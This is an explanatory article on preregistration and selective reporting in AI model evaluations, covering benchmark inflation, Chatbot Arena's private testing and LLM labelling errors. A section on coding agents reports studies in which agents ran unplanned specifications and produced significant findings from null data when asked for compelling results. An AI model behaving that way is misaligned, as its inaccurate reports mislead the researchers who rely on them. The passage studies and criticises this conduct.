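# Preregistration, attrition and substitution rules in AI model evaluations

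## What an evaluation study is and why its rules are fixed in advance

An evaluation study is a planned measurement or comparison of AI models on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Most today test large language models, which are programs that take in text and generate text in reply. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) use "model evaluation" for any test of what a model does with a given input, and "model comparison" for a study that evaluates two or more models and compares the results. They note that a comparison is only as reliable as the evaluations it is based on.

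Things go wrong while a study runs. Companies withdraw models, requests fail, a trial run exposes a fault in the instructions, or someone has to repeat the scoring. The researchers must then decide what to count, often after seeing the scores. Preregistration is the usual safeguard. Before they know the results, the researchers put their hypotheses, methods and analysis into a dated record that they cannot later alter. The record can include rules for attrition (the loss of a planned model after the study has begun) and for substitution (replacing the lost model with another model or another attempt).

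### The parts of a study

A study begins with a choice of models, and a model's name is often not enough to identify it. Researchers usually reach commercial models through an API, an interface that lets their own code send questions and collect answers. The provider may keep several versions of a model. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version, while an alias is a name whose underlying version the provider can change. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives "gpt-4-0125-preview" as an example of a snapshot and "GPT-4" as an example of an alias. Michaelov and colleagues list three 2024 versions of a single OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and the default could change with each release. They also cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions. If a provider updates an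 alias halfway through a study, the researcher will report results from two models as if they came from one. Using a snapshot removes most of this risk, though the provider may still change filters or other components around the model. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the researcher can keep a copy that stays the same.

Items are the individual questions or tasks in the study. The model receives each item in a prompt, which is the text containing the item and any instructions. Its reply also depends on settings such as a length limit and the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the wording. A run is one attempt by one model at one item. Because of chance, a second run on the same item may give a different answer.

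Researchers must then choose how to mark the answers. A few lines of code can mark multiple-choice questions. For open answers, researchers often use a judge, which is another language model with its own version, prompt and settings. Finally, the analysis requires decisions about which answers to exclude, how to turn verdicts into scores, which models to compare and which statistical test to use. A complete set of all these choices is called a specification, and Vaccaro reckons that a single research question can easily have thousands of defensible specifications.

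### An invented study and three disturbances

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Model A, a new release, answers general-knowledge questions better than Model B, its closest rival. The researcher also tests four other models, C to F, for context. Each of the six models attempts the same 400 items once, for a total of 2,400 runs, and one judge marks every answer right or wrong. If nothing went wrong, A would get 312 right (78%) and B 308 (77%). A score near 78% on 400 items has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a cautious researcher would call the two models level. A ranking would still put A first, but changing a handful of verdicts could reverse the order.

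Now the provider withdraws B after 300 items, of which it has 237 right. That gives B 79%, which beats A's 78%, but the 100 items B never reached happen to be harder than the rest. A leads again on the 300 items that both models attempted, with 240 right, or 80%. Counting the unanswered items as wrong would lower B's score to 59%, and removing B altogether would eliminate the main comparison. A researcher who expected A to win will be puzzled by B's 79%, investigate, and find that the missing items were harder. Comparing the models on shared items may well be the best choice, but if B's partial score had been 75%, the same researcher might never have investigated.

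A pilot run, a small trial before the main study, can cause the same difficulty earlier. Suppose the researcher tries 40 items and finds that many replies contain no clear final answer for the judge to mark. Two new wordings of the prompt both fix this. With the first, A gets 31 right and B gets 29; with the second, the scores are reversed. A researcher who believes A is the stronger model may think the second wording confuses A and that dropping it improves the test. The researcher also has to decide whether the pilot answers count towards the final result.

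The judge's scores can also change between passes over the same answers. On the first pass it gives A 312 and B 308. The researcher runs it again, and this time A has 309 and B 311. Reporting the first pass puts A ahead, reporting the second puts B ahead, and averaging them puts A ahead by one item. The reason for the second pass matters, because people check a result harder when it surprises them. If A and B are equally good and each pass is equally likely to favour either, a researcher who repeats the judging only when B comes out ahead, and then reports the second pass, will report A ahead with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2), or 3/4. The real bias is smaller, because two passes over the same answers agree far more often than two coin tosses, but it still favours A.

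Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. A researcher who registers the choices settles φ beforehand and computes T(y; φ). One who goes fishing computes the test under φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken claim that researchers typically do neither. Without any dishonesty, they compute one test, T(y; φ(y)), in which the choices depend on the data. With other data, they would have computed a different test that seemed just as reasonable.

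Running only one analysis does not make a p-value valid if the researcher would have chosen a different analysis for different data. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. That probability covers all the data sets that might have turned up, including those the researcher would have analysed differently. The same reasoning applies to a ranking of models with no p-value attached. How often a procedure puts model A first when A is no better depends on what the researcher would have done with different scores.

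### Where preregistration came from

Medicine had public registers first, originally to help people find trials rather than to fix study rules in advance. In 1997 the US Congress told the National Institutes of Health to create a register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The resulting site, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000, according to its official chronology, *History, Policies, and Laws*. The National Library of Medicine, which built the site, described it as a service to help patients and doctors find information, with over 4,000 studies at the start.

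In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) made registration a condition of publication in its 11 member journals. Its joint statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, said the rule was needed because sponsors and journals favoured trials with welcome results, and the others often went unreported. The journals would consider a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if its investigators had registered it by the time the first patients joined. The registration had to name the hypothesis and the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge the trial. Compliance was uneven, and the next year De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) complained in a follow-up, *Update on Trials Registration*, that some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Like an alias in a registered AI evaluation, that entry does not identify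 exactly what was tested. A systematic review, *Registration of published randomized trials*, estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% to 52% between 2005 and 2015.

It is harder to establish whether registration changed what trials found. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US government-funded heart trials. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, but the difference could also be due to something else that changed around 2000, such as there being fewer effective new heart drugs. Some evidence does point towards registration, because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant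 benefit on another cardiovascular measure, which their investigators could have reported as a success if they had been free to choose the outcome.

Psychology came to the idea about a decade later, after a difficult couple of years. In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people responding to future events. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) lists that article, along with several cases of fraud, among the shocks that made psychologists doubt their methods. Another shock came from an earlier paper by the same three psychologists, *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which simulated experiments with no real effect and let an imaginary researcher make some common choices about collecting and analysing the data. Choosing between two outcome measures and their average raised the false-positive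 rate from the nominal 5% to 9.5%. Adding participants when the first test found no significant effect raised it to 7.7%. When the researcher could do both, and could also choose whether to adjust for gender and whether to drop one of three conditions, the rate reached 61%. The paper also reports a real experiment with 20 students, which produced the statistically significant but impossible result (p = .040) that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

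Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later admitted in *False-Positive Citations* that they had dropped measures and participants themselves. They did not think their colleagues were cheats. They write that everyone knew the practice was wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

Gelman and Loken found the same looseness in two studies of the menstrual cycle published in the same journal in the same year. The first, on the colour of women's clothes, compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The second, on voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the other days. Both teams found a significant result, and neither had registered its rules.

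The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, then reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Its 270 contributors registered each protocol publicly before they collected data. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the average effect was about half as large in the repeats. A repeat can also fail by chance or because the setting differs, so these figures do not measure selective analysis alone. They were still poor enough to make preregistration respectable, and by then it had also become easy. The Open Science Framework, a free site for storing and time-stamping research plans, had opened in 2012, and AsPredicted, which asks eight short questions, followed in December 2015.

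### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

Researchers choose a confirmatory analysis before seeing the results and an exploratory analysis afterwards. In the invented study, the comparison of A with B on all 400 items is confirmatory. If the researcher then notices that Model D does strangely well on questions about law, that exploratory finding may be the most interesting thing in the study. But it is one of many patterns the researcher could have noticed, so it needs a test on new items before anyone relies on it.

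Some scientists feared that registration would discourage such discoveries. Nelson and colleagues answer that researchers who register can still explore as much as before, and readers can now tell which results came from exploring. That seems right, but people often confuse two distinctions when they label results confirmatory or exploratory. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* separates whether the hypothesis came before the data from whether the analysis was chosen before the data. The second distinction matters more for disturbed evaluations, since a researcher may have held the hypothesis about A and B all along and still have improvised the rule for B's missing answers.

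*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* raises a more basic objection, that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration. This is hard to dispute as a point of logic, because a researcher who would have applied the same rule to any data gets the same valid result with or without a public record. But the record gives other people evidence of what the researcher would have done if the scores had come out differently, which they cannot otherwise check.

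### Cheap reruns, while the model lasts

Gelman and Loken doubt that preregistration suits most of their work, which uses existing data on elections and public opinion that they know well. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend exploring first and then repeating the study under a registered protocol. They cite a team of psychologists who did this after finding a large, significant effect. The repeat had an estimated 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but found no significant effect (p = .59).

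To repeat an experiment on people, a researcher must recruit and pay new participants, whereas an AI model can go through the same 400 items again the same day for very little money. This difference affects every rule in an evaluation study. Vaccaro reports the view of the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration suits traditional experiments, where high costs already discourage a search through specifications, but has little to offer when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because a researcher no longer limited by expense can try dozens of specifications and publish one. Vaccaro also considers the objection that open code is enough of a safeguard, since anyone who doubts an AI experiment can cheaply rerun it, and replies convincingly that rerunning the published version reveals nothing about the versions the researcher discarded.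 A rerun on the same 400 items also doesn't show how the models would do on others.

The sceptic's rerun also depends on the provider. Michaelov and colleagues note that neither version of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number test is still available from OpenAI, so nobody can now replicate research on them. In the invented study, the researcher could have run B on the last 100 items until B was withdrawn, but after that could not add to the 300 answers already collected.

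## How unreported choices change benchmark results

If a researcher tried and discarded other versions of a study, readers can estimate how much those versions could change the result, even without seeing them. The calculation depends on whether the researcher was looking for a statistically significant result or a high score.

### Two calculations

Suppose a researcher runs k independent tests at the 5% level, and none of the effects tested for is real. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all k find nothing is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten tests and exceeds 50% once there are fourteen.

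Tests on the same data are rarely independent. Two scoring rules applied to the same answers will mostly agree, so adding the second raises the risk of at least one false positive by less than an independent test would. If the two agreed completely, the risk would stay at 5%. For k tests, the risk cannot exceed k × 5%, or 50% for ten tests, no matter how the tests are related. Simmons and colleagues got a false-positive rate of 9.5% from testing two outcome measures and their average. Three independent tests would have given 14%.

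Suppose a researcher tests ten variants of a model on 400 items each, and all ten have a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 3.8 points too high on average. The researcher then reports about 63.8% for a model that is no better than the other nine. The same calculation applies to one model tried with ten equally good prompts.

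| Versions tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average gain from reporting the best score (400 items, 60% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 23% | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 64% | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 92% | 5.5 points |

The last column also assumes that the variants' scores are independent, which would be realistic if each variant had its own random set of 400 items. Variants that share items tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), and the best of ten then gains 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.7 points at 0.8. Even a gain of 1.7 points is larger than the one-point gap between Models A and B in the invented study. Using 1,600 items instead of 400 would halve every figure in the column.

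If some variants are better than others, some of the winner's lead will be real. A researcher can separate this real advantage from luck by testing the winner again on new items, where the effect of luck disappears on average.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A public argument arose in 2025 over how much of a winner's lead is luck. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry statistical method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

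Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that some companies tested several unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena at once and published only the score of the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, just before the company released Llama 4, and 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard and the start-up Reka had one, while they found none from academic laboratories. The paper's conference abstract adds that one provider's public model entered the rankings in second place after 27 private tests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

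To estimate the benefit, they simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile. The best of 10 lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 lies 1.87 above it, so the standard deviation of the variants' scores would have to be about 65 points for the first figure and about 27 for the second.

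In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, criticises this weakness, objecting that the gain comes from a spread the researchers picked arbitrarily and has nothing to do with real Arena scores. LMArena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of wins against an equal opponent only from 50% to under 52%. It adds that this boost shrinks towards zero as visitors keep voting after the company has made its choice.

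Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replies that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since each score has a margin of about 20 points. But a company that is allowed to choose which score to publish can benefit from this noise, at least until enough new votes come in.

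LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. It also argues that any larger boost must come from a model that really is better, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This does not address the unequal number of attempts. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave one company a weaker family of models and many private tests, and gave its rival a stronger family and a single entry. The first company could still rank higher. Even if each published score were accurate for its model, a reader would be wrong to conclude that the first company generally builds better models.

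The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could use it. In its reply, it said it planned to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. That would remove most of the effect of luck on the score. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, namely a public limit on private variants (they suggest three at a time) and permanent publication of every score, including those of variants a company decides not to release.

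### The choice of prompt and model

Researchers who study models have many more things to vary than companies that sell them. Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro's simulation tested nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families on five estimation questions. It varied the general instruction (a human-like persona, an incentive or none), and used three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of introducing the anchor, and two rules on whether to exclude outliers. Together, these choices give 2,430 specifications.

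For each specification, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, on which zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore publish a defensible experiment showing that language models share this human bias, are immune to it, or show the reverse. The researcher could even pick three models from different families that all showed anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check, without mentioning the other models in the paper.

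Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and draws no conclusion from it about anchoring. The range probably exaggerates how much a typical researcher could change the result, because each specification uses only one question and most researchers would average over all five. Averaging would still leave 486 combinations of the other choices, though presumably with a narrower range of results. Some of the spread must also come from real differences between models.

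Unlike the simulation, which had no correct answer to compare with, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) could count mistakes as well as show disagreement. The researchers collected 37 social science tasks in which people had already labelled texts, for example by marking sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models label the same texts, using at least five prompts for each task. For 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions.

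The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and hypotheses where they did not. GPT-4o was the most reliable model in the study, but its labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They also missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%.

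Those error rates assume that the researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt without looking at the results. Choosing after seeing the results could produce many more errors. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced the 94.4% figure to 69.7%.

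That last figure also shows how dependence changes the calculation for k tests. Seven models with at least five prompts each make at least 35 combinations, and these models had false-positive rates of 26% to 30%. If their errors had been independent, at least one combination would almost certainly have been wrong on each hypothesis. Instead, all the combinations were right on about 30% of hypotheses, so the errors must have clustered on the others.

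Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give p = .06 and the model's labels give p = .04, the result counts as a false positive although the evidence has hardly changed. False positives were most common near the .05 threshold, but Baumann and colleagues also found many errors far from it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and since larger ones made fewer mistakes, current models would probably do better. Progress may be slow, though, because a Llama model with 70 billion parameters still had an error rate of 32%, compared with 37% for one with 8 billion.

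Like these models, a judge in an evaluation study reads text and assigns a label. High accuracy is some protection, but in one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. In the invented study, a judge that is wrong about 4% of answers will mismark 16 of each model's 400. Model A leads B by only four answers, so the judge's mistakes can easily reverse the order if they happen to favour B's style of writing. A researcher who has tried several judges can also choose the one whose mistakes best support the result they want.

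### When an AI agent does the analysis

Many researchers now leave part of this work to coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists said they used one regularly. An agent may try dozens of specifications in a few minutes, and its user may see only the last. The evidence is mixed on whether agents search for a significant result when nobody has asked them to.

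AI agents vary their methods without being asked to. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Anthropic's agent Claude Code the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses, and the copies differed substantially in how they measured things. Some agents also run more analyses than they planned. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used a neutral request to ask Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each. Claude Code ran 53 specifications on average, 2.6 times as many as its written plan implied, while Codex ran 18, about as many as planned.

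Only 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, so the extra specifications did not push it towards a positive answer. That figure rose to 90% when Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select supporting results, although the estimates hardly changed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is also fairly reassuring. Its reviewers read the code and logs from two AI research projects that agents had carried out, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but abandoned them for negative results, whereas 7 of the 11 people surveyed had expected cherry-picking.

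*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examined cases in which agents reported a clear effect in data that contained none. In most of them, the agent had either misunderstood what a p-value means or tried several statistical models and chosen the one with the most significant result.

The wording of a request greatly affects what an AI agent reports. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets about a fictional employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked an agent running GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 datasets for which its code worked. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, did so 54% and 88% of the time. Each of Luna's analyses looked sound by itself. When the researchers ran the same code on new data, it gave a significant result only 4% to 6% of the time, as a valid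 test should. Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one false positive in about 60% of datasets if the outcomes were independent, so Luna must also have tried different subgroups or forms of the regression.

Telling agents what to believe has less predictable effects than asking them for a compelling result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent had to fit 100 statistical models in ten rounds and report one. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first round, then drifted apart, and the gap widened again when the agents chose what to report. Gunsilius and colleagues obtained much the same result with the same Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, but found no such effect with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.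 Luna's resistance to a stated belief did not predict its behaviour when asked for a compelling result, when it found something significant in 97 of 99 empty datasets.

### Why reused test sets held up

Two studies of image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, found much less score inflation on old public benchmarks than people had feared. Severe inflation seemed likely because researchers test new models on the same items for years, keep what works and publish the improvements, which amounts to picking the best of a very large number of attempts.

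In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small labelled photographs, and matched the original as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a wide range of models. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added the larger ImageNet collection and reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

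The follow-up study attributes these drops to the new images being slightly harder. If years of selection had caused them, the newest models should have dropped most, since they had the longest history of selection behind them, but they dropped least. A one-point lead over another model on the old test set became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The improvements were real, and the rankings largely survived.

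Test set size is part of the explanation. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points. Picking the best of a thousand equally good models would add about one point to the reported accuracy, and less in practice because all the models are tested on the same images. A model with 60% accuracy on a 400-item test has a standard error eight times as large.

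An image benchmark also leaves a researcher few choices once the model is ready. The test images and correct labels are fixed, the score is the percentage correct, and there is no prompt to write. Vaccaro similarly argues that traditional benchmarks and experiments on AI agents are both cheap to rerun, but that a benchmark's standard test set and metric leave less to adjust. Anyone who knows the benchmark would notice if a researcher dropped the hardest questions or redefined success.

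Even when a language-model benchmark fixes its questions and reference answers, the researcher still chooses the prompt, the model version and settings, the number of attempts and the marking method. Baumann and colleagues held the texts, the human labels and the regression constant, and by varying only the model and prompt they could produce a false positive for almost every hypothesis without a real difference. The studies of image classifiers are good evidence that people can compare models on a large shared test set for years without ruining it, but they give much less reason to trust a 400-item study whose author tried ten prompts.

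## What a preregistration fixes and when it binds

A preregistration has to list every choice that could change the result, which is tedious but manageable with a good form. It also has to be filed before the researcher knows which choices would produce a favorable result. That is hard to guarantee when the models are already commercially available and cost almost nothing to query, because the researcher could have tested them first.

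### What to write down

Vaccaro offers a template for experiments with AI agents. Researchers first enter the exact version of each model and, if they use an API, the API version and date of access. For an open-weight model, they enter a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. They also note any quantisation, a form of compression that can alter a model's answers.

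A preregistration also fixes the temperature and other settings that control randomness, the maximum length of a reply, how long the software waits for one, and how many times it retries. The retry limit can change a score substantially. For example, a model might return no usable answer on 20% of attempts, independently each time, and get 75% of its usable answers right. If failures count as wrong, it scores 60% with no retries, 72% with one and 74% with two. A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the scores can choose any of these.

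Researchers copy their prompts into the preregistration word for word, including standing instructions and worked examples. If a judge model grades the answers, they record its version and prompt, and state what they will do when it refuses to grade an answer or when judges disagree. They also state how they will handle garbled replies, refusals and replies blocked by a filter. They name the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect. Any other analysis they report counts as exploratory.

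Researchers who plan to repeat the study with other prompts or models list them all beforehand and report the results for every one, so that they cannot keep only those that gave the result they wanted.

The template also has a field for earlier work, where researchers disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tried them on, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Vaccaro adds that someone who tested fifteen prompts before settling on one has not necessarily done anything wrong. Readers still need to know the number, because the best of fifteen prompts may have scored highest partly by luck.

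For the invented study of Models A to F, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Six dated snapshots, A to F, each reached through its provider's own API |
| Prompt | Full text, the same for all six models |
| Settings | Temperature 0, replies of up to 500 words, 60-second wait, two retries |
| Judge | One dated snapshot, full judging prompt, one pass |
| Exclusions | None; a reply with no clear answer after two retries counts as wrong |
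| Primary outcome | A's percentage correct minus B's, on all 400 items |
| Decision rule | Call one model better only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero |
| Pilot history | Two prompts tried on 40 items that are not among the 400; A led with one, B with the other |

With these entries, the researcher could not announce that A had won by four answers, because the interval would almost certainly include zero. But the entries include no rule for what to do if the provider withdraws B. Vaccaro's account of the template covers missing replies but not missing models, so the researcher would have to add a rule on whether B's 300 answers still count.

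### Other forms and official guidance

A few years before Vaccaro's template, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer's *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) proposed preregistration for natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. They drew up separate questions for different kinds of study and hoped that discussion would turn these into one general form. They also argued for registered reports, in which peer reviewers assess a plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. Vaccaro's template doesn't require approval, so it is quicker to use but also easier to fill in badly.

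*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) makes registration one step in a six-phase procedure, meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established way of working. The phases are goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and review. A team begins by writing down why it wants the evaluation, because many evaluators decide what to measure without stating the purpose. It registers its plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, it completes the record with a report explaining any departures from the plan. The record can be public, or open only to a review board or another trusted party.

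PREP-Eval puts the pilot run after registration, so readers can see the plan as it stood before the pilot changed it. Vaccaro expects most piloting to be finished before registration, which gives a cleaner final plan, but readers must then rely on the researcher's own account of how the plan was developed. PREP-Eval seems better on this point, provided the team documents each later change.

Carro and colleagues also argue that commercial developers in particular should preregister, because the reports that leading companies publish with their new models contain very little about why they chose certain benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. Among official evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute has said that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

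General official guidance is less detailed. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide first covers objectives and the choice of benchmarks, then how to run an evaluation, then analysis and reporting. Evaluators therefore settle the purpose and the benchmark first, but that alone doesn't fix the prompt, the exclusions or the statistical test. The guide is voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

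*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls preregistration best practice in its glossary. The glossary describes an unusually demanding version, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up access to the model. Oddly, the main text takes evaluators through their work step by step but has no step for registering anything. It does tell them to define precisely and in advance what they mean to measure, and to record which settings they tried and discarded.

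The Network also recommends dividing the items before any tuning begins. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported score. In the invented study, that would leave 80 to 120 of the 400 items for the reported score, and the standard error of a score near 78% would rise from about two points to about four. The Network adds that the number of items matters more than the percentage, so a researcher with 400 could reasonably tune on 50 and keep 350.

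### Registering after the results are in

A registry's timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date. A researcher who wants to keep the plan private can get similar proof by publishing a hash, a code computed from the plan's file, immediately and the file itself later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file has not changed. But a timestamp or a hash doesn't show what the researcher had already seen.

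Suppose the researcher in the invented study tries ten prompts on Monday and picks the one that puts A furthest ahead. The researcher registers that prompt on Tuesday and runs the study again on Wednesday. The dates are genuine and the plan predates the published answers, even though the researcher chose the prompt based on Monday's results.

This trick would tend to fail in an experiment on people, because Wednesday's run would need new participants and Monday's luck would not carry over. Here the same models answer the same 400 items. At a temperature of zero they mostly repeat their earlier answers, so the prompt that favoured A on Monday will favour A again. The registered run therefore adds almost no evidence, although it looks like a confirmation.

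Vaccaro's template ends with an attestation, a signed statement that data collection has not begun. With the attestation and the pilot history, a researcher who has already started collecting data must lie to hide it, rather than simply not mention it. Some people who would leave out a detail will not sign a false statement, so the attestation is worth having, though Vaccaro concedes that it guarantees nothing.

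Carro and colleagues see public registration as a deterrent to this covert "post-registration", because other people can comment on the plan. If a reviewer or an oversight body requires even a minor change, the finished study no longer matches the approved plan. This deterrent works well where data are expensive to collect, but a researcher testing AI models can make the change and rerun everything the same afternoon. The revised study may still give a different answer, so the researcher takes some risk, but much less than the risk of having to discard a year of interviews.

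A preregistration is more convincing when the researcher could not have seen the data before writing the plan. Someone else can withhold the test items until the plan is public, or write new ones afterwards. An outside evaluator who receives an unreleased model on a known date can show that the plan came first, which is presumably why the Network sets its deadline before access begins.

### Waiting for the next model

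Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered test on a model that nobody could have tried beforehand because its developer had not yet released it. They are mainly concerned with research that uses a language model as an instrument, for example to label texts, and with p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Their protocol has four steps:

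1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis on existing models.
2. The researcher registers all of this, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for a provider to release an eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on the first such model and reports the result.

The eligibility rule has to be precise, because a researcher who can argue about which model counts as "next" can choose between results again. Thomas and colleagues want an outsider to be able to apply it to any new release. They recommend naming the model families, setting thresholds such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding beforehand what to do if a new family appears. They have fitted these points into the eight questions on the AsPredicted site. The researcher also states, under "other", what happens if a provider retires a model.

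Their own registration, dated 25 March 2026, covered general conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It excluded small models and special-purpose ones, such as those for writing code. If several eligible models came out together, the one listed earliest would count.

The preregistration also had rules for dropping items and models. If a reply did not contain exactly one permitted label, the software would query the model once more with identical settings and drop the item if the second reply also failed. If more than half of a model's replies were invalid, the researchers would discard its results and move to the next eligible model. xAI released Grok 4.20 six days after the researchers registered, and it became the test model.

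They tested the protocol on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models sorted 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on two consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had done anything to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs.

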